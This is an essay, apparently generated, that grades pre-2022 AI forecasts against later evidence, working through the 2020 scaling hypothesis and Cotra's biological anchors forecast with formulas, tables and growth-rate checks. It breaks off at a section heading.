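# Which analyses of AI from before 2022 held up: structural arguments compared with capability forecasts

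## Two kinds of analysis and how to grade them afterwards

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence will be able to do, when, and how it will affect people. Before AI systems that write fluent text reached the general public in late 2022, forecasters mostly used two methods. Some reasoned from conditions that change slowly, such as who owns the computers, what they cost to run and what their owners gain by hurrying. Others measured how fast AI was improving or its inputs were growing, and extrapolated the trend. Enough years have passed to check much of what both groups wrote.

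Checking which older analyses held up can help researchers choose what to study. Anyone starting a project on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) or AI strategy (how companies and governments should handle the technology) needs a subject that will still matter when the work is finished, but the news moves faster than most projects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, counted four leading laboratories that released major new models within 25 days in late 2025. An international report on AI safety published in January 2025 needed two updates by the end of the year. If arguments from 2019 about ownership and incentives still describe the world and forecasts from that year do not, that is a reason to study ownership and incentives. If the forecasts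 did better, following capability trends closely seems a better use of time. One kind of analysis might also be better at predicting who gains from AI, and the other at predicting when advances arrive.

### Arguments from structure and forecasts from trends

A structural analysis is an argument about AI's future based on ownership, costs, infrastructure, institutions and incentives. Each of these is a slow-moving driver, meaning a condition that changes over years and shapes many separate events. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) used "structural" in roughly this sense in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, where they urged analysts to look beyond the person who misuses an AI system or the engineer who builds it carelessly. They argued that the danger would often be about the same if that person had behaved differently, so it may be more useful to study the conditions that made the harm likely than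 the act that triggered it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example that if AI brings increasing returns to scale, so that a firm's advantage grows with its size, then AI will favour big companies and may push markets towards monopoly. This argument can be made without measuring how good AI is at anything, and it contains no dates or numbers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were writing about risk, but structural analysis as defined above also includes predictions about who will profit from AI or how much electricity it will use.

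A capability-trend forecast extends measured trends in AI's inputs or performance, or estimates when AI will be able to do a task. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If that growth continued for five years, training runs would be roughly 1,000 to 8,000 times larger. Predicting what a model trained with 1,000 times the computing will be able to do requires a second, much shakier judgement. Sarma and colleagues add that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

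Many works mix the two. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes a trend, but competition, a structural fact, helped to sustain it. Every chip maker knew that it would fall behind its rivals if it didn't keep up with the curve, and the American industry association planned around it. Gordon Moore himself, whom Sarma and colleagues quote, called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Structural arguments can also depend on trends. An argument that only rich firms will be able to train the best models, for example, relies on a trend in training costs. The two labels therefore describe which kind of premise a work relies on most.

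### The AI background

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them through repeated small corrections. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given performance as methods improve. Forecasters multiply the gains from both to measure growth in "effective compute". If training compute quadruples in a year and better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance, effective compute grows eightfold.

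Researchers score and compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. High scores can mislead because test questions leak into the training text and developers tune their models for the most closely watched tests.

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, an LLM that scored about 44 percent on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects on which human experts score about 90 percent. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent on MMLU in 2023, after which the leading models' scores were too close together for the test to be much use in comparing them. Attention moved to longer tasks. In December 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that take a human professional nearly five hours. (These figures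 come from Sarma and colleagues, whose text LLMs mostly drafted and whose citations the human authors checked.) As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and more than a billion people use AI.

Mathematics shows how quickly a forecast can come due. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30 percent. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*

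### A grade in four parts

A prediction can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so a single mark of "right" or "wrong" throws away most of what a reader wants to know. The grade used for every case has four parts:

- **Direction:** did things move the way the author expected?
- **Mechanism:** did they move for the reason the author gave?
- **Size:** did they move by about that much?
- **Timing:** did it happen about when the author said?

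Suppose someone predicted in 2015 that speech-recognition software would halve its error rate by 2018 because phones would supply far more recordings to train on. The error rate did halve, but in 2020, and nearly all of the improvement came from a new training method applied to the old recordings. The forecast was right about direction and size, two years too early on timing, and wrong about mechanism. Grading it "mostly right" would be fair overall but harmful, because a reader who trusted it in 2015 would have collected more recordings, which contributed little to the improvement.

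To grade a forecast's timing, a grader has to know which event the forecast dated. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people use it widely and from when it measurably changes productivity or jobs. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both turn out to be correct, so it would be a mistake to grade the computer scientist's forecast against employment statistics.

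### The Arb scale

There is a cruder method for comparing large numbers of predictions, and Karnofsky describes its origin in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are called the "Big Three" of science fiction and are famous for their stories, so nobody could say he had picked them for their foresight. Arb excluded their fiction and reviewed 475 files, about a third of their nonfiction. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, reported that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

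Arb gave each prediction a correctness score: 0 if it was unambiguously wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, 2 if it was unambiguously right. A difficulty score ran from 1 to 5:

| Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | common knowledge at the time |
| 2 | what most experts already expected |
| 3 | a guess, but one in line with the trend |
| 4 | ahead of the trend, or unusually specific |
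| 5 | far-sighted, with no trend to extend |

Arb called the product of the two scores, which ranges from 0 to 10, smartness. The invented speech-recognition claim came true two years late, so it scores 1 for correctness as a near miss. It scores 3 for difficulty because it was in line with the trend, so its smartness is 3. A claim from the same year that phones would still have microphones in 2020 scores 2 for correctness and 1 for difficulty, so its smartness is 2. It seems right that the near miss scores higher than the safe prediction.

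The scale favors bold claims, though. A claim of difficulty 5 with a one-in-four chance of coming true has an expected smartness of at least 2.5, which is more than a certain claim of difficulty 1 scores. A forecast that only extends a trend belongs at difficulty 3 and can never score above 6, even if it comes true exactly. The scale also doesn't account for mechanism, so the speech-recognition claim gets its 3 points even though its explanation is wrong. The scale is useful for sorting a long list of predictions, but much less useful for deciding which kind of reasoning to trust.

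### What goes wrong when people grade

Vague wording is the biggest obstacle to grading old forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* includes some that anyone can check and some too vague to check. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, which a grader can check by looking up the actual figure. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 leaves unclear whether a program that only plays excellent chess would count. Another 1964 forecast, of "wide access" to a central store of data between 1971 and 1991, comes true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. A grader who admires the author will tend to choose the reading that fits. Under the strict rule, a vague claim is a hit only if every reasonable reading of it came true.

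Hindsight is harder to guard against, because knowing what happened changes how difficult a prediction seems. Arb's scorers had to guess, decades later, how far each prediction had departed from the conventional wisdom of its day. In 1964 Clarke predicted that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were. The scorers lowered its difficulty rating to 3. Karnofsky disagreed, and thought it more impressive than any of the Clarke predictions that stayed at 4 in the strictest category. Neither side could look up the answer, but records from the time, such as surveys of what experts then expected, help with such judgments, and a few exist for AI.

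People also remember the famous successes and forget the rest. Open Philanthropy observes that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list old predictions that look prescient, while skeptics list the embarrassing ones. Both lists can be accurate. Grading every checkable claim in a whole document guards against this kind of selection.

Even a full count means little without a baseline for how well simple guessing would have done. Anyone can build a good record with predictions like "in 10 years, world population will be larger than 5 billion". The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in his forecasting tournaments by giving each question a fixed set of answers, so he knew a random guess would be right half or a third of the time. Very few AI predictions from the 2010s had a fixed set of answers. Stated confidence would also help, because a forecaster who is right half of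 the time has done well if she claimed 50 percent confidence and badly if she claimed 90 percent. Open Philanthropy found that long-range forecasts often come without any stated confidence.

The natural baseline for a capability-trend forecast is a straight-line extrapolation of the earlier trend. For a structural analysis, the baseline is no change, which is harder to beat than it sounds because slow-moving conditions mostly stay the same. An author who wrote in 2018 that the largest technology companies would still be large in 2026 therefore deserves very little credit for it.

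### Why structural claims are harder to score

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's monopoly example doesn't specify which markets would become concentrated, how much, or by what year. The claim is also conditional, so it goes untested if AI doesn't bring increasing returns to scale. A grader can say something about the claim's direction and mechanism, but not its size or timing.

A forecast with a number and a date can be wrong about direction, mechanism, size or date, while a structural claim without them can be wrong only about direction and mechanism. Anyone who simply counts failures will therefore find that structural analysis held up better, partly because its claims were less specific. The fair procedure is to compare both kinds on direction and mechanism, and to record a missing size or date as missing rather than correct.

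Mechanism is also hard to grade, because it is a claim about causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural thinking with the European railways of 1914. The railways' interlocking timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which on a prominent reading helped cause the First World War. Historians still dispute this more than a century later, even with the archives open. Some verdicts on why AI developed as it did will also have to be provisional.

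An undated claim can still be useful. Someone choosing a research topic may get more from a correct account of which way things are moving, and why, than from a correct year with no explanation.

### The nine cases

Each case had to meet three conditions. The work had to appear by the end of 2021, so that ChatGPT could not have influenced it. People working on AI alignment or policy had to have read it and argued about it. And its main claims had to be at least partly checkable against evidence available in December 2026. Four of the nine cases lean towards capability trends: the scaling hypothesis, the biological anchors forecast, the expert surveys and benchmark forecasts, and a year-by-year story about the period to 2026. Another four lean towards structure: jobs and productivity, control of chips and data, energy and hidden labour, and competition between developers. The ninth, a long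 argument over whether AI would arrive as one system or as an economy of many, has plenty of both.

The sample is not random. Influence is one of the selection criteria, and some works are influential today because they turned out well, so the sample again favors famous successes. It also excludes claims that nobody can check yet, which may be disproportionately structural. A sample of nine is too small for meaningful percentages. Even if one kind of analysis clearly scored better, its method might not be the reason, since the better-scoring authors might have known more about AI or picked easier questions.

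## The scaling hypothesis of 2020

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that neural networks will keep gaining abilities as developers make them larger and train them on more data with more compute, without needing fundamentally new ideas. In 2020 few researchers believed it. Its supporters relied mainly on a set of curves that OpenAI researchers published in January of that year and on GPT-3, which followed in May. It is the purest capability-trend forecast of the nine cases, but its best-known advocate also predicted what companies would do with the technology, and those predictions were much less accurate.

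### The curves

Developers track a language model's training by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability: 0.69 if the model gave it a 50 percent chance, 2.30 if it gave it 10 percent. The model's loss is the average over a long text that it hasn't seen before. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

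Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss falls as training grows. They trained many Transformers, the type of network behind the GPT models, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The smallest had 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the largest 1.5 billion. As long as the model was the right size for the compute and the data didn't run short, the loss followed a simple formula:

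$L(C) = (C_c / C)^{0.050}$

Here $C$ is training compute and $C_c$ is a constant fitted to the measurements. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. A thousand times the compute cuts the loss by about 29 percent. Halving it takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, roughly a million.

The regularity of the relation impressed people, even though those returns seem poor. It held across eight orders of magnitude of compute and showed no sign of bending at the largest amounts. Kaplan and colleagues found that the network's shape hardly mattered, since changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. Models that predicted the training text better also predicted other kinds of text better, by about the same amount. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the curve has to flatten eventually, before the loss reaches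 zero.

### From better prediction to new abilities

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that a falling loss would bring new abilities, without which it would be of little interest. He was writing about GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input.

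In Gwern's explanation, a network trained to predict text first learns which letters are common, then how to spell, then which words tend to occur together, then grammar. Each step lowers the loss and is harder than the one before. The last remaining errors are in predictions that depend, for example, on knowing that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, or on remembering that a character died ten sentences ago. A model that got these right as often as a person does would have to understand roughly what a person understands.

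He had known this argument for years but hadn't found it convincing. The approach might have required more text than exists, or a network too large for anyone to build. GPT-3 changed his mind because he had expected the curve to bend by about 100 billion parameters, and it didn't. He came to favour what he called the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have a design that scales, they can "simply train ever larger" networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. He contrasted this with the view he attributed to DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, that researchers would first have to invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind and then scale it up.

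The argument gives a reason to expect new abilities but no way to tell which ones, or when. Loss is an average over every token, and an important ability may affect very few of them. Gwern's example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that has learned nothing about gender gives "he" and "she" equal probability, which adds one bit of loss on that word. Spread over the seventy-odd characters of the sentence, the difference is less than 0.02 bits per character. A change that small is barely visible on the loss curve, even though any reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once.

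Gwern estimated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and that another thousandfold increase in compute would bring it to about 1.24. The halving can't be right, because by the formula it would have taken about a million times GPT-2's compute. He appears to have taken GPT-2's loss in bits, which use logarithms to base 2, and GPT-3's in natural logarithms. In matching units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 cut it by only a quarter. The correction helps his case, because if a cut of a quarter was enough to produce GPT-3's new abilities, the next cut, of 28 percent, ought to produce at least as much. He asked himself what abilities that cut would bring and answered "I don't know", and he knew of nobody else who did.

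That gap never closed. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

### What the sceptics expected

According to Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), the consensus when the GPT-3 paper came out was that it was a disappointment, because OpenAI had built a model over 100 times larger than the last one and got moderate gains on benchmarks. The sceptics had a point about the benchmarks, since Gwern himself had written in 2020 that nothing in the standard scores would lead anyone to expect what GPT-3 could do. He relied instead on samples of its writing, which are easier to cherry-pick than benchmark scores.

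A more careful objection appeared in *larger language models may disappoint you*, a LessWrong forum post written when GPT-3 was still the leading model. It accepted that the loss would keep falling and that people would make "wonderful new things" with bigger models, but predicted that these models wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. Their text would sound more like abstract reasoning, but they would stay weak at it compared with their other skills, and "little will come of it".

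This forecast failed badly if it is applied to AI systems in general, as the Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 shows. It is harder to judge if it covers only larger text predictors with nothing added, because developers did add to them.

### Two corrections

The first correction concerned how to divide extra compute between a larger network and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of it into size. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the network about 5.4 times as large and using only about 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, connects this advice to the building of very large models such as GPT-3.

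*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found, from training over 400 models, that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, the exam benchmark on which the much larger GPT-3 had scored about 44. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed the original paper's confidence intervals.

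So the people who read the 2020 curves as a reason to build the largest possible network had wasted much compute. Gwern had thought it useful to aim for trillions of parameters, but in 2022, after Chinchilla, he predicted that parameter counts would stop growing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that leading models now train on up to 100 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller network is cheaper to run.

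The second correction is more serious for the hypothesis because it concerns what developers scale. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, is now only the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers also let models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more compute at the time of use. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from RL.

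Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about the time that heavier RL, longer reasoning and more compute at the time of use arrived. It couldn't separate their effects because all three came within a few months of each other. One of its four measures, built from unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. This is the pattern one would expect if each company sped up when it adopted large-scale RL, though nostalgebraist was proposing that explanation as an alternative to the more popular view that AI coding agents caused the later jump.

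Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines how much of the progress since then has come from outside pretraining, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal pretraining loss, performance still improved over time at about half the rate of the leading open models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov wasn't sure that the result applies to the closed models of the big laboratories.

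The hypothesis also held that scaling would bring progress "without new ideas". Patel and Han combined the training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and tested them on small models. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The largest runs in the study used about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, so the split may be different at the frontier. Patel and Han also think these figures understate the importance of the design work, which mattered mostly because it stopped very large training runs from breaking down. This evidence fits a looser version of the hypothesis better than the strict one, because people did need new ideas, but many of them were ways to use more compute.

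### The loss record of 2026

Until recently outsiders couldn't check whether the curves had continued, because the leading companies kept their losses secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), whose title refers to another way of expressing loss. Pachocki's view, which would fit easily in Gwern's essay, is that the intelligence comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that most other techniques only harness it.

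Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it.

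Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining loss, although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from RL and reasoning. Anyone who had used pretraining loss to forecast abilities in 2023 would have predicted stagnation.

The cause of the acceleration is in dispute. When compute grows steadily, a power law gives yearly falls that slowly shrink, so a sevenfold speed-up needs another explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers the unexciting explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and unused computing capacity all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits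 the test sample is small.

None of this tests the exponent of 0.05, because OpenAI plotted loss against dates and the 2020 formula relates loss to compute. Raschka asked for the same graph with compute on the horizontal axis, which would settle the question. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 research and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and it also falls over time. He still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he stresses that it leaves out everything RL adds.

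### Gwern's predictions for 2022 to 2024

Gwern's follow-up, written in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, is unusually good material for grading because he listed what he expected over the next two years and later added bracketed notes on how the predictions turned out. He left many items unmarked, including a prediction that self-driving cars would make no major progress. The table gives some of the technical predictions. The outcomes follow his notes, except for theorem proving, which he didn't mark.

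| Prediction in May 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Having models reason in steps, and training them on their own best answers, will bring further large gains | Hit; the gains were still coming in 2025 |
| Someone will build a good music generator | Hit (Suno and Udio) |
| Deep learning will take over the analysis of tabular data | "Largely true", by his own marking |
| Automated theorem proving may be close to a sudden leap | Hit, though the largest results came after the two years |
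| The largest vision models will stop falling for images designed to fool them | Unproven; researchers mostly dropped the question |
| Models will learn continually while in use | Research supports it, but developers had not put it into practice |

This is a good record for someone writing in a hurry about a fast-moving field. He says his most important mistake was a non-technical prediction, that the big technology companies would be "too terrified of PR" to let the public use their models directly. He expected them to use the models behind the scenes to rank search results and answer simple questions, and thought only professionals would realise how capable the models were. Striking applications would have to come from startups. He even expected that if somebody built a capable general agent, its owner would keep it off the market.

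OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Gwern later described it as a somewhat improved version of InstructGPT, a model tuned to follow instructions, with a more convenient web page. He had foreseen the technology, since InstructGPT was among the first things on his list of what would keep getting better. But he hadn't foreseen how fast the public would adopt it or how that would affect everyone else. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered the company's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, to merge, and assigned DeepMind to build a competitor, Gemini.

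This was an error about incentives. A large company that releases an embarrassing chatbot when nobody else has one risks its reputation and gains little. Once a rival has the users, staying out becomes the bigger risk. The companies' fear of bad publicity was real in May 2022 and probably didn't vanish in November, but the risk of losing users to a rival now outweighed it. Gwern had treated their caution as a fixed trait when it depended on what their competitors did. He might have caught the mistake by thinking about rivalry between firms, but not by measuring loss or benchmark scores.

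He doesn't feel bad about the miss, because he thinks such "Sputnik moments" are impossible to predict, and nobody, even inside OpenAI, expected this one. That seems right about the date and the product, but it is less convincing about the reaction. Someone who knew very little about neural networks could have predicted in 2022 that Google would release a chatbot if a competitor's became a sensation.

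His 2020 essay contains a similar mistake. He thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race because Google Brain was too focused on products and DeepMind didn't believe in scaling, and for two years he was right. He also asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment, which was close to the right question, but he based his answer on what researchers believed rather than on what their employers stood to lose.

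### The grade

The scaling hypothesis was right about the direction of AI progress, against most expert opinion. Extending the loss curve would rate only a 3 for difficulty on the Arb scale, but predicting in 2020 that the curve would lead to broadly capable AI deserves at least a 4.

The hypothesis was partly right about the mechanism. More compute and more data, applied to fairly simple networks, produced abilities that nobody had programmed. But the 2020 advice allocated too much compute to model size, and from 2023 to 2025 OpenAI's models improved while their pretraining loss barely moved. Gwern did imagine a future system that added reinforcement learning to a huge pretrained network, and a 2025 note marks the passage "Roughly, yes". But he phrased it as a question, so it can't count as a prediction.

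The formula of Kaplan and colleagues passed its first numerical test, since GPT-3's loss was about what the curve implied. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the exponent has held at the compute levels of 2026. Nobody made a numerical forecast for abilities, so the size of those gains can't be graded against a prediction.

The hypothesis also had no date, so its timing is recorded as missing. The biological anchors forecast, published the same year, estimated dates from compute.

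Gwern's prediction about the big companies was wrong in both direction and mechanism, since fear of bad publicity didn't decide the matter. The prediction covered two years, and the release of ChatGPT disproved it after about six months.

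## The biological anchors forecast of 2020

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when "transformative AI" (TAI) would arrive. TAI means AI powerful enough to speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3 percent a year to 30. Open Philanthropy had asked her for the estimate. Her median date was 2050, and for several years many arguments about AI timelines started from her draft.

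Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI using only the methods of 2020. She then projected how much compute the biggest spender could buy in each later year, and how much algorithmic progress would lower that requirement. The forecast date is the first year in which someone can afford the training run.

### Six guesses at the requirement

Nobody knew how much compute TAI would take, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. She put the human brain at about $10^{15}$ operations per second and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because engineers' designs were cruder than evolution's. For four of her six anchors she then used this formula:

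$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$

$F$ is the compute the model uses per second of experience, and $P$ is its number of parameters. $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples the model needs, with $K$ about 1,700 and $\alpha$ about 0.8. $H$, the effective horizon length, is the number of seconds of experience in one example.

Cotra's example is a model that can learn a new video game as fast as a person. She guessed that its size would need to be between that of a bee's brain and a mouse's, with $F$ at $10^{11}$ and $P$ at 3 billion, which gives about 65 billion examples. If each example is an hour of play, training takes about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. That would have cost about 200 million dollars in 2020, which she thought explained why nobody had done it.

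Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon. A customer-service call lasts minutes, though much of the skill is in predicting the next few words. But TAI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution selected animals for that ability over whole generations. She therefore made three versions of the brain-sized model, with short, medium and long horizons. Her genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon but far fewer parameters, while the lifetime and evolution anchors estimate the total compute directly.

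| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of about 30 seconds | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | Only as many parameters as the genome has bytes (750 million) | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of about 9 hours | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
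| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of about a year | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computing by animal brains since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | – | 10% |

The evolution figure comes from multiplying $10^{21}$ creatures by the $10^4$ operations per second of a nematode worm and by the $10^{16}$ seconds since neurons appeared. For the last row, Cotra assumed that TAI wouldn't arrive this century.

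Cotra reasoned that if a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP could transform the economy, some company would already have paid for it. She therefore ruled out training requirements below the largest run of 2019 and lowered the probability of those up to $10^{27}$ FLOP. This adjustment removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's.

### Money, chips and methods

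The other half of the model projects spending on training runs, the price of compute, and improvements in methods. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar 2023) lists these projections with page references. Cotra expected a billion-dollar training run by 2025 and a 100-billion-dollar run by 2040. She based the 2040 figure on what companies could raise. Microsoft and Alphabet each had over 100 billion dollars in cash, and could borrow a good fraction of their market value for a lucrative enough project. Beyond that, she capped a single run at 1 percent of the largest economy's yearly output, using the Manhattan and Apollo projects as guides. She expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years, and better methods to halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

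Together these gave an 8 percent chance that someone could afford TAI by 2030, 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra also published two alternative sets of inputs, one conservative and one aggressive. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the probability of TAI by 2036 as 2 percent with the conservative inputs, 18 percent with her best guess and 45 percent with the aggressive inputs. In 2022 she moved her own median earlier, to 2040.

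In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts in tournaments, about several of the quantities Cotra had forecast. Their median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was 35 million dollars. Many of them had applied a modest multiplier to current costs, which seemed to have settled at around 10 million. Hadshar found the forecast already too low by July 2023. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost an estimated 400 million dollars to train. Cotra's forecast of a billion dollars was two or three times too high, while the superforecasters' was more than ten times too low, although they had two more years of data. Cotra did better on spending because she had asked what companies could afford and what they stood to gain. When Hadshar put the superforecasters'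 numbers into Cotra's model, its median date for transformative AI moved to about 2090.

### Checking the growth rates

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built a more elaborate version in which the share of economic tasks that AI can do depends on effective compute, and this automation speeds up the research on chips and methods that produces the next AI systems. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his central result as about three years from AI that can do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. His model put full automation in the early 2040s.

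In 2025, John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against measurements by Epoch AI, and the essayist Scott Alexander also applied the results to Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Alexander wrote that both forecasters were close on spending and chip prices but "got killed on algorithmic progress", which they put at about 30 percent a year when the measured rate was about 200 percent. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives an equivalent rate, with models becoming three times cheaper to develop each year. Over six years, 30 percent annual growth multiplies efficiency by about 5, and 200 percent multiplies it by about 730.

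Alexander's article gives 3.6 both as the yearly multiple by which the forecasters expected effective compute to grow and as the measured growth in physical compute. The measured figure fits his total, since 3.6 times 3.0 is about 10.7. The forecast figure needs care because it doesn't match Crox, who puts growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5 times a year and measured growth at about 12. It also doesn't match Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, which multiply out to about 2.4.

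The difference matters because small changes in a growth rate compound. The medium-horizon anchor is nearly twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute of roughly $10^{23}$ FLOP. If effective compute multiplies by $g$ every year, growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes $12 / \log_{10} g$ years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross | Arrival, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
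| 2.5 (Davidson's original model, according to Crox) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 (the forecasts, according to Alexander) | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 (measured, according to Alexander) | 12 | 2032 |
| 12 (measured, according to Crox) | 11 | 2031 |

The lower forecast rate reproduces Cotra's published median, which is another reason to prefer it. The higher rate would account for only about ten of the 18 years between 2050 and 2032.

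Crox's figures also show more sources of error than Alexander identifies. If Davidson's effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year and 30 percent of that growth came from better methods, his physical compute grew about 1.9-fold a year, whereas Crox's measured range is four- to fivefold. Davidson was therefore too low on physical compute by about the same factor as on algorithmic progress. Cotra's spending forecast was much more accurate up to 2025, but she expected spending to double only every two years after that, and it has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year.

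Correcting the growth rates wasn't enough to bring Davidson's model to 2030 either. With Epoch AI's numbers alone, the forecast for full automation moved from 2040 to late 2034. Crox reached 2030 by also lowering the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of the work of AI research. He admitted that this judgement was hard to ground in data, so the hardest part of the problem, how much compute is enough, still rested on an estimate.

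### How algorithmic progress came out so low

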